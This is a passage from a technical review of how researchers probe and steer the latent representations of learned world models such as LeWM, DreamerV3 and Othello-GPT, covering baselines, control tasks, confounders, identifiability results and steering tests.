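| Block angle | 0.902 / 0.187 | 0.745 / 0.446 | 0.979 / 0.050 |

LeWM does better than PLDM on every measure. DINO-WM has the highest correlation for all three quantities and the lowest errors, apart from the odd error for the agent's location. With nonlinear probes, all correlations are at least 0.97. Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM's latents capture physical structure and that LeWM remains competitive with DINO-WM. They suggest that DINO-WM benefits from its encoder's pretraining on about 124 million images.

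The table supports ranking LeWM above PLDM. It is weaker evidence that learning to predict the future made LeWM's latents encode physical quantities, because it has no baselines for raw pixels or an untrained encoder. The agent in PushT is a dot on a plain background, so its location should be close to a linear function of the pixels, and a pixel probe with enough data might do well. The block's angle is a harder test because no simple weighted sum of pixels gives it, and the three models also differ most on it.

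DINO-WM is a useful baseline because its pretrained encoder stays frozen. Its high correlations show that probes can read positions and angles from an encoder with no training on dynamics. LeWM's scores are impressive for a small encoder trained only on PushT, but one could not tell from the probe scores alone which of the two encoders had learned to support prediction.

Later papers have used the same test. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) repeats it on a model that learns to predict the results of whole sequences of actions. Its linear probes match or slightly beat LeWM's for the two locations but do worse for the block's angle. Its nonlinear probes recover the physical state more accurately than LeWM's, and the paper credits the new training objective for this.

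Maes and colleagues also probed a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Positions are again easy to read from LeWM, with correlations of 0.997 for the cube and 0.991 for the end effector. For the cube's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis), the correlation is 0.062 for LeWM, 0.061 for PLDM and 0.176 for DINO-WM, and even the best nonlinear probe reaches only 0.304. Maes and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of encoding fine rotational detail in compact latents.

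The labels may also record something the image does not show. If the cube's faces look alike, a quarter turn leaves the picture unchanged, and no encoder could recover the full angle. Garg shows the general problem in small transformers that learn to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the best achievable R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the available range that it recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² did not show that the representation had become worse. A strong network trained directly on the images to predict the cube's yaw would give a similar upper limit, which would show whether LeWM's encoder loses the angle or never had access to it.

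### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Some baselines test the probe instead of the encoder. A probe with many weights can fit its data even when the latents contain nothing relevant. Shuffling the labels between frames reveals how much this matters, because it destroys every real connection between latent and label. For least squares with d weights, n fitting frames and roughly Gaussian latents, the expected R² on shuffled labels is about

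−d / (n − d − 1)

With 8,000 fitting frames, that comes to −0.02 for LeWM's 192 entries and −0.24 for DreamerV3's 1,536. A value near −0.5, like Zhang's, would require about one weight for every three frames. A value that low suggests overfitting. If so, a better penalty might also raise the scores for the ball.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also use shuffled labels, but their control probe takes the true physical state as input instead of a latent. They use one control for each task and quantity, so all models are compared with the same baseline. This control cannot detect overfitting caused by a model's larger latent, so they also need the held-out episodes.

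Shuffled labels have no pattern at all, which makes them an easy baseline to beat. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a harder one for language models. They probed ELMo, a network that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task selectivity. (Zhang uses "selectivity gap" for something else, the difference in R² between a nonlinear and a linear probe.)

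| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control task. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised much of the answer.

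Selectivity can also separate encoders on which probes reach similar accuracy. Linear probes reach 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that receives the same word vectors, so training barely improves accuracy. But selectivity is 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relies more on recognising individual words, while the probe on ELMo has to use information the network computed from context.

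Control tasks are open to two good objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when an untrained model replaces the trained one, so the control score also depends on the representation, though it is meant to isolate the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

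World models have no direct counterpart to a recurring word, but a control task could divide the PushT table into small squares, assign each a random number, and train the probe to predict that number from the latent whenever the block is in the square. A linear probe with 192 weights could memorise few of these numbers, while a large nonlinear probe might learn many. Control tasks are therefore most useful for checking nonlinear probes. When a linear probe scores highly, the main worry is that the quantity it predicts is already easy to read from the input.

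### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has both the latents and the labels, Bob has only the latents, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The online code is one of their two methods for measuring how many bits this takes.

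1. Alice sends the first small block of labels without any compression.
2. Both of them train the same probe on all labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predicted probabilities to compress the next, larger block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is small if the probe predicts well after few examples. If the probe becomes accurate only at the end, the earlier blocks take many bits to encode.

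On ELMo's word vectors before any context enters, the online code is shorter for parts of speech (173 kilobits) than for the control task's random labels (302 kilobits). This suggests that the vectors encode parts of speech better, even though a probe is more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights, while the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. Description lengths hardly changed with the probe's size or random seed, whereas rankings by accuracy sometimes reversed.

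The same idea applies to a regression. If the errors are Gaussian, a probe with a given R² saves −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per label compared with guessing the mean. The scores that *PhyLatent* reports for growing amounts of data on the cube task allow a rough calculation if we treat the physical state as a single quantity and send it in blocks that end at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100% of the data. The online code then saves about 0.88 bits per label with LeWM's latents and 1.39 with *PhyLatent*'s. Using only the final R² values gives 0.98 and 1.49. *PhyLatent*'s advantage is about half a bit either way, so the online code adds little here. It would matter more for two models with similar final scores but different learning curves. *PhyLatent* also trains on related physical labels, so the paper does not treat the probe as independent validation.

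### Whether an encoder can add information

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to probing. They define the goal of a probe as estimating the mutual information between a quantity T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on an input X can increase the information it carries:

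I(T; encoder(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

If the encoder never maps two inputs to the same output, the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this holds for BERT, a language model, because two different sentences will practically never produce identical vectors. Its representations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we would learn only about language from a perfect probe, not about BERT. They also conclude that researchers estimating this information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weak probe underestimates it.

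Applied to world models, the argument means that a probe can reveal information the encoder lost, but cannot show that it added any, since a detail such as the ball's position was already in the image. LeWM compresses a 224 × 224 color image, or 150,528 numbers, into 192 numbers, and may well discard something. If a strong nonlinear probe with plenty of data fails to recover the position from those 192 numbers, but the same kind of probe succeeds on the image, that is evidence that the encoder lost it.

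DreamerV3's latent also depends on earlier frames and actions, so the inequality indicates that a fair raw-input baseline for velocity would use the same history.

The usual reply is that the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption as their example. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but everyone else can use only the plain text. They define usable information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

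I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) equals the mutual information between Y and Z. If V contains only small networks, computation on Z can increase this difference, just as decrypting a message gives a human reader more usable information.

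Linear probes are a special case of this definition. When V consists of linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y. A linear R² therefore measures how much of a quantity a linear predictor can use. In Zhang's study, the raw pixels held little or no linearly usable information about the ball, given the available frames, while the models' internal states held a large amount.

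Ease of access matters because other parts of an agent use the latent. DreamerV3's reward head, critic and policy all take it as input, and they can learn faster if they do not first have to learn to extract the ball's position. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of simple probes may be to show whether later components can easily exploit the information, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

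Their own experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about a word's part of speech than fastText's, since they identify the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower. The study was designed to measure how much information the vectors contain, but its probes had limited data and could not extract everything, so it measured how much they could extract.

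But this reply justifies a linear probe only to the extent that the rest of the agent resembles one. LeWM's dynamics model has about 10 million parameters and may use information that a linear probe misses. The dynamics model could therefore have access to the position even if the linear score is low, and a high score does not show that the model uses it.

### Confounded quantities

A probe can predict one quantity by reading another that varies with it in the data. In Breakout, for example, a competent player keeps the paddle under the ball, so a probe could predict the ball's horizontal position well from a latent that contained the paddle's position and nothing about the ball.

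The effect of a confounder on a probe's score is easy to calculate. Let y be the quantity of interest and c the confounder, both scaled to mean zero and variance one, with correlation ρ. The best linear probe that reads only c predicts ŷ = ρc and has an R² of ρ². If the same probe is then tested, without refitting, on data in which y and c are independent, its mean squared error is 1 + ρ² and its R² is −ρ². With ρ = 0.9, the R² falls from 0.81 to −0.81, whereas a probe that reads y itself would keep its score.

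This test is fairly easy to run in a simulator, because researchers can place the agent and the block independently. A drop in the score is still ambiguous if the new frames look unlike any in the encoder's training data, since the encoder may handle them badly.

In Zhang's Breakout frames, the paddle's position probably explains little of the score for the ball. The raw-pixel probe had almost exact access to the paddle's position, so if that position predicted the ball's well, the probe should have scored much higher than −1.31 on the ball.

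Time can also be a confounder. *Probing LeWM*, a blog post, encodes 20 expert episodes of PushT and plots the latents in two dimensions. Each episode forms its own cluster, and the latents move steadily through it as the episode progresses. The post interprets this as a sign that the encoder tracks progress in the task. But in expert episodes the block also gets closer to its target over time, so a probe for the block's position could use any information about elapsed time in the latent. Testing on separate episodes stops the probe from using episode identity, but it could still use time, because time and position are related in the same way in the test episodes.

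Shuffling labels can control for a confounder if the shuffle preserves it. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of networks that process sequences, exchanges whole series of labels between sequences, so each label stays at its original time step. On a task with nested brackets, the control probe had 24% accuracy, no better than guessing from the time step alone, while the real probes reached 100%. For PushT, one could likewise exchange the block's recorded path between episodes. A probe that relies only on the time step would do as well on the exchanged labels as on the real ones.

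*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels within groups instead. Its probes predict which of a language model's hidden states go with success. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Breakout version would shuffle the ball's position among frames with nearly the same paddle position.

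Conditional probing directly measures how much a latent improves prediction beyond a known confounder. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on the confounder and the latent together, and another on the confounder with zeros in place of the latent. The difference in performance is the latent's contribution. If the paddle alone predicted the ball with an R² of 0.64, and the paddle and latent together reached 0.85, the latent would contribute 0.21.

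The baseline can also come from the model itself. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examines what a diffusion model's hidden activations reveal about physics beyond the model's current estimate of the finished motion. The same comparison would be useful for DIAMOND, whose activations may contain the ball's position only because the frame it is about to generate shows the ball.

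Conditional probing and shuffling within groups both require researchers to identify and measure the confounder first. Starting the agent and the objects in independent random positions also breaks correlations that nobody thought to check, at least until the agent begins to push objects.

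## What it means that a variable is linearly readable

A linear probe can only add up the entries of a latent with fixed weights. It cannot multiply two entries or apply a threshold, so if it can recover the ball's position, the latent must already hold that position in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This is the main reason researchers prefer linear probes. With a more powerful probe, it is harder to separate what the model computed from what the probe computed. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses none of its input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

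### Linear and nonlinear scores

Researchers often fit a small neural network, called a nonlinear probe, to the same frozen latents and compare its score with the linear probe's. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the latent contains the quantity in a form that takes further computation to extract. For example, in Zhang's study of Atari world models, the linear probe for the ball's position in Breakout has an R² of −0.27 at one decoder stage of DIAMOND, after the bottleneck, while the nonlinear probe reaches 0.91. Zhang attributes this to skip connections, which carry activations from early stages of the network directly to late ones.

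The gap of 1.18 exaggerates how nonlinear the representation is. The negative linear score is a sign of overfitting, and a stronger penalty would probably bring it to about 0 or above, leaving a gap of 0.91 at most. The gap also depends on the game and the layer. On Pong, a linear probe at the same stage reaches 0.95, and at DIAMOND's bottleneck on Breakout the gap is 0.04.

Zhang calls this difference the "selectivity gap", which is easy to confuse with Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity", the probe's margin over a control task. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still uses "selectivity" in Hewitt and Liang's sense. High selectivity in that sense is reassuring, but a large selectivity gap means that the linear probe misses something.

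When correlations are close to 1, a small difference between them can mean a large difference in error. *GOLeWM* (2026), which adds separate vectors for objects to a LeWM-style model, reports results for both linear and nonlinear probes on PushT. In one run, the correlation for one quantity rises from 0.985 with the linear probe to 0.996 with the nonlinear one, which reduces the share of variance left unexplained, 1 − r², from 3.0% to 0.8%.

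Linear and nonlinear probes can also rank models differently. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* adds an extra training target to LeWM. In TwoRoom, this lowers the linear probe's score for position and raises the nonlinear probe's. The paper concludes that the new latents encode position better but in a more entangled way.

### Information that a linear probe misses

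A low linear score does not show that information is missing from the latent. A latent that holds the coordinates of the agent and the block determines the distance between them, but no weighted sum of those coordinates gives that distance. Similarly, if a latent entry u varies symmetrically around zero, the best linear probe for predicting u² from u has an R² of 0, even though u determines u².

A linear probe can fail even if the network stores every quantity as a direction, because there may be more quantities than dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at a time. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with linear methods. This crowding is less likely to explain a low score on PushT, where LeWM has 192 dimensions for a handful of physical variables.

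When concepts share dimensions, a linear probe can be perfectly accurate on the combinations of concepts in its fitting data and still fail on new ones. A probe for the block's position should therefore also be tested on combinations of agent and block positions that were absent from its fitting data.

### Readable variables can be mixed together

A high linear score does not show that the model stores the variable in a unit of its own. Suppose a block has horizontal position p and vertical position q, and the latent contains

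u = (p + q)/√2,  v = (p − q)/√2

A linear probe recovers p exactly, as (u + v)/√2, although neither u nor v equals p and raising u alone moves the block along both axes. A probe can likewise recover the true variables from any invertible linear mixture of them. Least squares finds weights that undo the mixing, so the probe scores the same as it would without the mixing.

Moving a representation along a probe's weights can also change variables other than the one the probe reads. Suppose a representation has coordinates u = p and v = p + q, where p and q are the variables of interest. The probe for p uses only u, but raising u while holding v fixed raises p and lowers q by the same amount.

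*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows that latents can have the same linear score whether each entry matches one true variable or mixes several. The method freezes an encoder, estimates how each observed variable depends on each latent entry, and then rotates the latents to make these dependencies as sparse as possible. In synthetic tests, the entries were mixtures before the rotation and matched the true variables almost one to one afterwards. The linear R² stayed the same because a rotation loses no information. The rotated latents did better in all six tests of modules that can act on only a few entries at a time, for example to edit one property of a scene. The method cannot separate two true variables that affect exactly the same set of observed variables.

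### When training recovers the true variables

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, a network trained without labels must encode physical variables linearly. LeJEPA is a training method that pulls the latents of two related observations together (alignment) and uses SIGReg, the regulariser in LeWM, to push the distribution of latents toward a standard Gaussian.

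The theorem starts from a world with N true variables s. An unknown process turns s into an image, and the encoder computes a latent z = h(s) from that image.

1. The true variables are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. The second observation of a pair comes from s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and the correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable.
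3. The latent has exactly N entries and follows a standard Gaussian distribution.

The alignment loss then has a lower bound:

E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N

An encoder reaches the bound only if z = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A linear probe on such a latent recovers every true variable perfectly.

The proof splits each latent entry into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two observations, the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of the entry's variance in each part, its total correlation is

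w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 and the quadratic part only 0.81. The regulariser fixes the variance, so the encoder can minimise the distance between the two latents only by making every entry linear.

This works only when the variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues consider a wider class of worlds, in which the variables are independent, their distribution does not change over time, and each changes by a function of its current value plus independent noise. In such a world, the most predictable function of a variable either always increases or always decreases with it. That function is linear only if the variable's log density is quadratic, which means that the variable is Gaussian. For any other distribution, the best latent is a nonlinear function of the variable. This reverses a classic result about separating linear mixtures of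 signals, in which separation fails only for Gaussian signals.

A further theorem applies to planning in a latent space that is a rotation of the true variables. A rotation preserves distances, so if the cost depends only on distances, the best plan in the latent space is also the best plan in the true variables. This isn't guaranteed for a linear map that stretches some directions, even though a linear probe can read its output equally well. The theorem also assumes that planning uses the true dynamics, expressed in the latent space, and a learned dynamics model may not match them.

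### Recovery and control cost in experiments

In synthetic worlds that meet the conditions, the linear R² stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 variables. Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on images of Reacher, a two-joint arm. With Gaussian joint angles, the linear R² reached 0.95. With images from recorded episodes of a trained controller, pairs eight frames apart gave the best results, with a linear R² of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist.

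They also ran the regression in the other direction, predicting the latent from the joint angles. This R² was again 0.95 for the Gaussian data, but never above 0.50 for the recorded episodes. At eight frames, a probe could therefore read both angles fairly well from the latent, even though a linear function of those angles explained only about half of the latent's variance. Part of the drop may come from the test images, which had Gaussian joint angles for every encoder. The encoders trained on episodes were therefore tested on a different mix of poses from the one in their training data.

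The control-cost test followed a straight line in latent space from a start image to a goal image and found the nearest known image at each step. The cost was the length of the resulting path in joint angles divided by the shortest possible length. Paths from the Gaussian encoder were statistically indistinguishable from the ideal, and across encoders the cost fell as the linear R² rose. This supports the idea that linear recovery gives the latent space a useful geometry. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the test involved no actions and no dynamics model.

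### What ordinary control tasks break

Tasks such as PushT violate most of the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens in a control task |
|---|---|
| Gaussian variables | Positions have hard limits and angles wrap around |
| Independent variables | The block moves only when the agent pushes it |
| The same distribution at both times | Expert episodes drift toward the goal |
| Equal correlation over time | The agent moves while the block rests |
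| Enough information in the image | A single frame does not show velocity |
| One latent entry per variable | LeWM has 192 entries for a handful of variables |
| Direct alignment of the two latents | A dynamics model predicts one latent from the other and an action |

Unequal speeds matter because a nonlinear function of a slow variable can be more predictable than a fast variable. In the Reacher episodes, the correlation over eight frames was 0.992 for the shoulder angle and 0.982 for the wrist angle. By the rule in the proof, a quadratic function of the shoulder angle would have a correlation of 0.992² ≈ 0.984, slightly higher than the wrist angle's. An encoder with only two entries could lower its loss by encoding this function instead of the wrist angle.

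Extra latent entries can prevent that, but *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that a Gaussian target alone does not determine which part of an oversized latent carries the true variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder more latent entries than the world had variables, the surplus entries mostly collapsed in one world and encoded nonlinear functions of the true variables in another, depending on how the observations mixed the variables. A linear probe could still recover the true variables well in both worlds.

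In the paper's tests, adding a learned predictor made almost no difference to recovery: R² was 0.989 without one and 0.988 with a small neural network. The paper does not prove that recovery holds with a learned predictor, since a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted latent. The predictors it tested also did not receive actions.

Klindt and colleagues argue that the guarantee weakens only gradually when its assumptions do not hold exactly, and they prove a bound on the recovery error when training falls short of the optimum. But the bound still assumes the Gaussian world, so it does not cover hard limits, contact or unequal speeds. The high linear scores that Maes and colleagues report for positions on PushT are therefore compatible with the theorem but do not follow from it.

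### Physical variables in video encoders

Linear readability also changes from layer to layer. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two families of large video encoders. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing the pixels of those parts. They trained one probe to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. In V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell toward the output.

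In videos of a single simulated ball, linear probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from early layers, but its direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the encoder. A probe on the final layer alone can thus understate what an encoder has computed.

The model encoded the direction of motion across many dimensions. Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the axis it used from the activations, and fitted another to what remained. They had to repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the probes dropped to chance, and up to 80 times near the output. When they tried to change the encoded direction by shifting the activations along one probe's axis, the decoded direction was still more than 80° from the target. Shifting them along all the probes' axes brought it within half a degree.

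Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders do not hold compact state variables like those of a physics engine. The results are good evidence that a high linear score need not come from a single direction. They are weaker evidence about which directions the network relies on, because later layers could still use only a few of the 40 to 50. The shifts do not settle this either, because Joseph and colleagues measured their effect with another probe.

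### Fine-tuning as an alternative test

Researchers can fine-tune a model instead of probing it frozen, continuing to train its weights to predict the quantity of interest. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the structure it is supposed to measure. They compared several ways of reading out the gravitational force from a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits, using 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

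| Method | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

During fine-tuning, the neurons that changed most became less correlated with speed and distance, so someone who examined only the fine-tuned model might conclude that the transformer had learned nothing about gravity. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass. More varied data might have done less damage, so the result does not show that fine-tuning always erases such correlations.

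Fine-tuning can also make it seem that a model learned a variable in its original training when it actually learned it from the fine-tuning labels. On simulations of a supernova, the original models predicted the next state badly, and linear probes for the internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning a whole model raised the correlation to 0.71. Because the original models had failed to capture the dynamics, Internò and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned model learned the energy from the new labels.

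Internò and colleagues chose the layer for the orbit probe using the same 50 test sets they used to report its score, so 0.91 is probably a little too high, but the error is far too small to explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.05. The experiment is strong evidence for freezing the model but weaker evidence for keeping the probe linear. They group nonlinear probes with the invasive methods, but a nonlinear probe on frozen activations leaves the model unchanged, and it did about as well as the linear probe on the orbits. It did better in the early layers, because the force became linearly readable only deeper in the network.

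## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe has its own weights, so it can find information in the latent that the dynamics model doesn't use. Suppose one entry of a latent holds the block's position and the dynamics model multiplies that entry by zero. A linear probe can then recover the position perfectly, but the rollout is the same wherever the block is. To test whether a model uses a quantity, researchers change it in the latent and observe the effect on the predictions.

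*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that in the language model BERT, a probe's performance on a property did not correlate with how much the model's word predictions depended on that property.

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied networks that encode and then decode a two-dimensional fluid flow. One direction in the latent representation predicted the flow's spectral shape (how its energy divides between large and small swirls) with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the representation along that direction barely changed the decoded flow.

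A later experiment in the same paper suggests one reason, which is that a probe can read a quantity in one part of a network while the decoder takes it from another. Modgil built networks in which a decoder could get the spectral shape from either a small code or a larger content pathway. When the content pathway held an intact copy of the shape, none of three networks had a direction in the small code that controlled the shape. When Modgil added noise to that copy, three of five networks had one.

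### Steering along the probe's direction

The most direct test is steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's unit weight vector to the latent:

z′ = z + αŵ,  ŵ = w / ‖w‖

Here w is the probe's weight vector and α is the size of the shift. The researcher then runs the dynamics model from z and from z′ with the same actions and compares the predictions. The edit changes the probe's reading by exactly α‖w‖, so if the labels are in centimetres, a shift of α = 5/‖w‖ changes the reading by 5 centimetres. If the model uses the direction as the probe does, the predicted block should appear 5 centimetres from where it would have been, and the rest of the scene should stay the same until the block touches something.

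Zhang ran a version of this test on IRIS playing Breakout, shifting the hidden states at layer 5 of the Transformer. Zhang measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the shift, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every quantity. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, and suggests that it relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

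The correlation is weak evidence for the first conclusion, because a larger push in almost any direction changes the output more. For small shifts, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ α² ŵᵀFŵ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. The divergence therefore grows with α² along any direction that affects the predictions at all. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97. Zhang's correlations for the ball and the paddle are also 0.97, so a random direction could well have scored the same.

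The remedy is to repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does for a language model. If the probe's direction matters, it should have a much larger effect than the random vectors. Zhang doesn't report this control, or whether the predicted ball or paddle moves to where the shift should put it. The paper measures only the divergence and the share of tokens that change, and both would also rise if the edit garbled the bricks.

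The small divergences suggest that the ball mostly did not move. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of KL changes the probability of any outcome by at most √(KL/2), which is about 3 percentage points for the ball and 13 for the paddle. In a separate test, Zhang replaced single input tokens, and replacing the most important one gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. The divergences for the edits are averages, so a few frames could have changed much more, but an edit that reliably moved the ball should have produced an average above 0.002.

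The paddle and ball probes also have weight vectors of different lengths, so the same α changes their readings by different amounts. A fair comparison would move both objects by the same number of pixels. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single direction is a coarse intervention and recommends more targeted methods.

### The size of the shift and the choice of readout

A large shift can take the latent outside the range that the model normally produces. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that an effective steering vector in a language model moved the hidden state tens of times further than the natural difference it was meant to imitate. The vector had almost no effect when rescaled to the natural size. Steering results are therefore easier to interpret if α is reported in standard deviations of the latents along ŵ. Without that standard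 deviation, it is hard to tell whether Zhang's α of 40 keeps the latent within its normal range.

A null result needs a control too, since edits at the chosen point in the model might never affect the output. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot policies, tests whether a robot's turns depend on a readable signal for rotation. It compares each edit with edits of the same length in 20 random directions. As a positive control, it also steers along the direction for the target's bearing, which shows whether an edit at that point can change the turn.

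The probe that supplies the steering direction must not also be used to measure the effect of steering. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) steered VideoMAE, a video encoder, along the direction of a layer-5 probe that separates physically possible videos from impossible ones, then used the same probe to score the result. Adding the vector at layer 5 raised the predicted probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0. But the edit changes the probe's reading by α‖w‖ regardless of what the network does, so a large enough edit guarantees these results. Alam also reports that edits at layers 6 to 11 flipped no judgments and takes this as evidence that the effect is localised. But those edits could not have affected the probe's judgments, because the probe reads layer 5, which is computed before the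 edited layers.

Joseph and colleagues steered the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 and used a better readout, a probe trained on different videos from the ones that supplied the steering directions. Shifting the model's activations along the axes of 20 probes reduced the average distance between this probe's reading and the target angle from 82.9° to 11.9°. The edit therefore does not depend on one set of probe weights, but the test does not involve V-JEPA 2's own predictions.

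### Edits with a known right answer

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) is the classic example of a more convincing test. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello with legal ones, without ever showing it a board. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from its activations better than linear ones did. The researchers then edited the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is much stronger evidence than a change in output alone, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the edited board, and random damage is unlikely to produce that particular set.

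*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that the board was linearly readable after all if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The labels matter because a piece's absolute colour depends on both the player to move, coded as s = ±1, and whether the piece belongs to that player, coded as c = ±1. The colour is the product sc, which a linear probe cannot compute from s and c. With the new labels, adding vectors to the activations was enough to control the model's moves.

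Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, so these edits are weak evidence about continuous motion. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested motion in three video generators by steering which way a ball rolls. They used only random seeds for which the ball rolled left without intervention. In all three models, pushing the activations toward the probe's "right" direction made the ball roll right in some of these videos, and did so more often than a text prompt asking for it. Pushing toward "left" never made the ball roll right. This shows that the object itself moves as intended. A random direction would have been a stricter control than "left", because pushing toward "left" holds the ball to its original course.

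Kneifl and colleagues could steer the model only with probes that had a separate vector for each position in the video. Probes on averaged activations predicted other physical quantities well, but adding such a probe's single vector at every position did not produce usable steering.

Liu and Chen (2026) study dynamics over many steps in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their recurrent world model has a latent of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs.

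1. They run the simulator twice from the same history, changing one component of one disc's velocity in the second run.
2. From training examples of such pairs, they find the main directions in which the model's two latents differ.
3. They fit a linear map (with a constant) from the physical state and the requested velocity change to a shift along those directions.
4. On new examples, they apply the shift once and let the model predict 12 steps without further observations.
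5. They compare the result with the simulator's edited run, and with rollouts after no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

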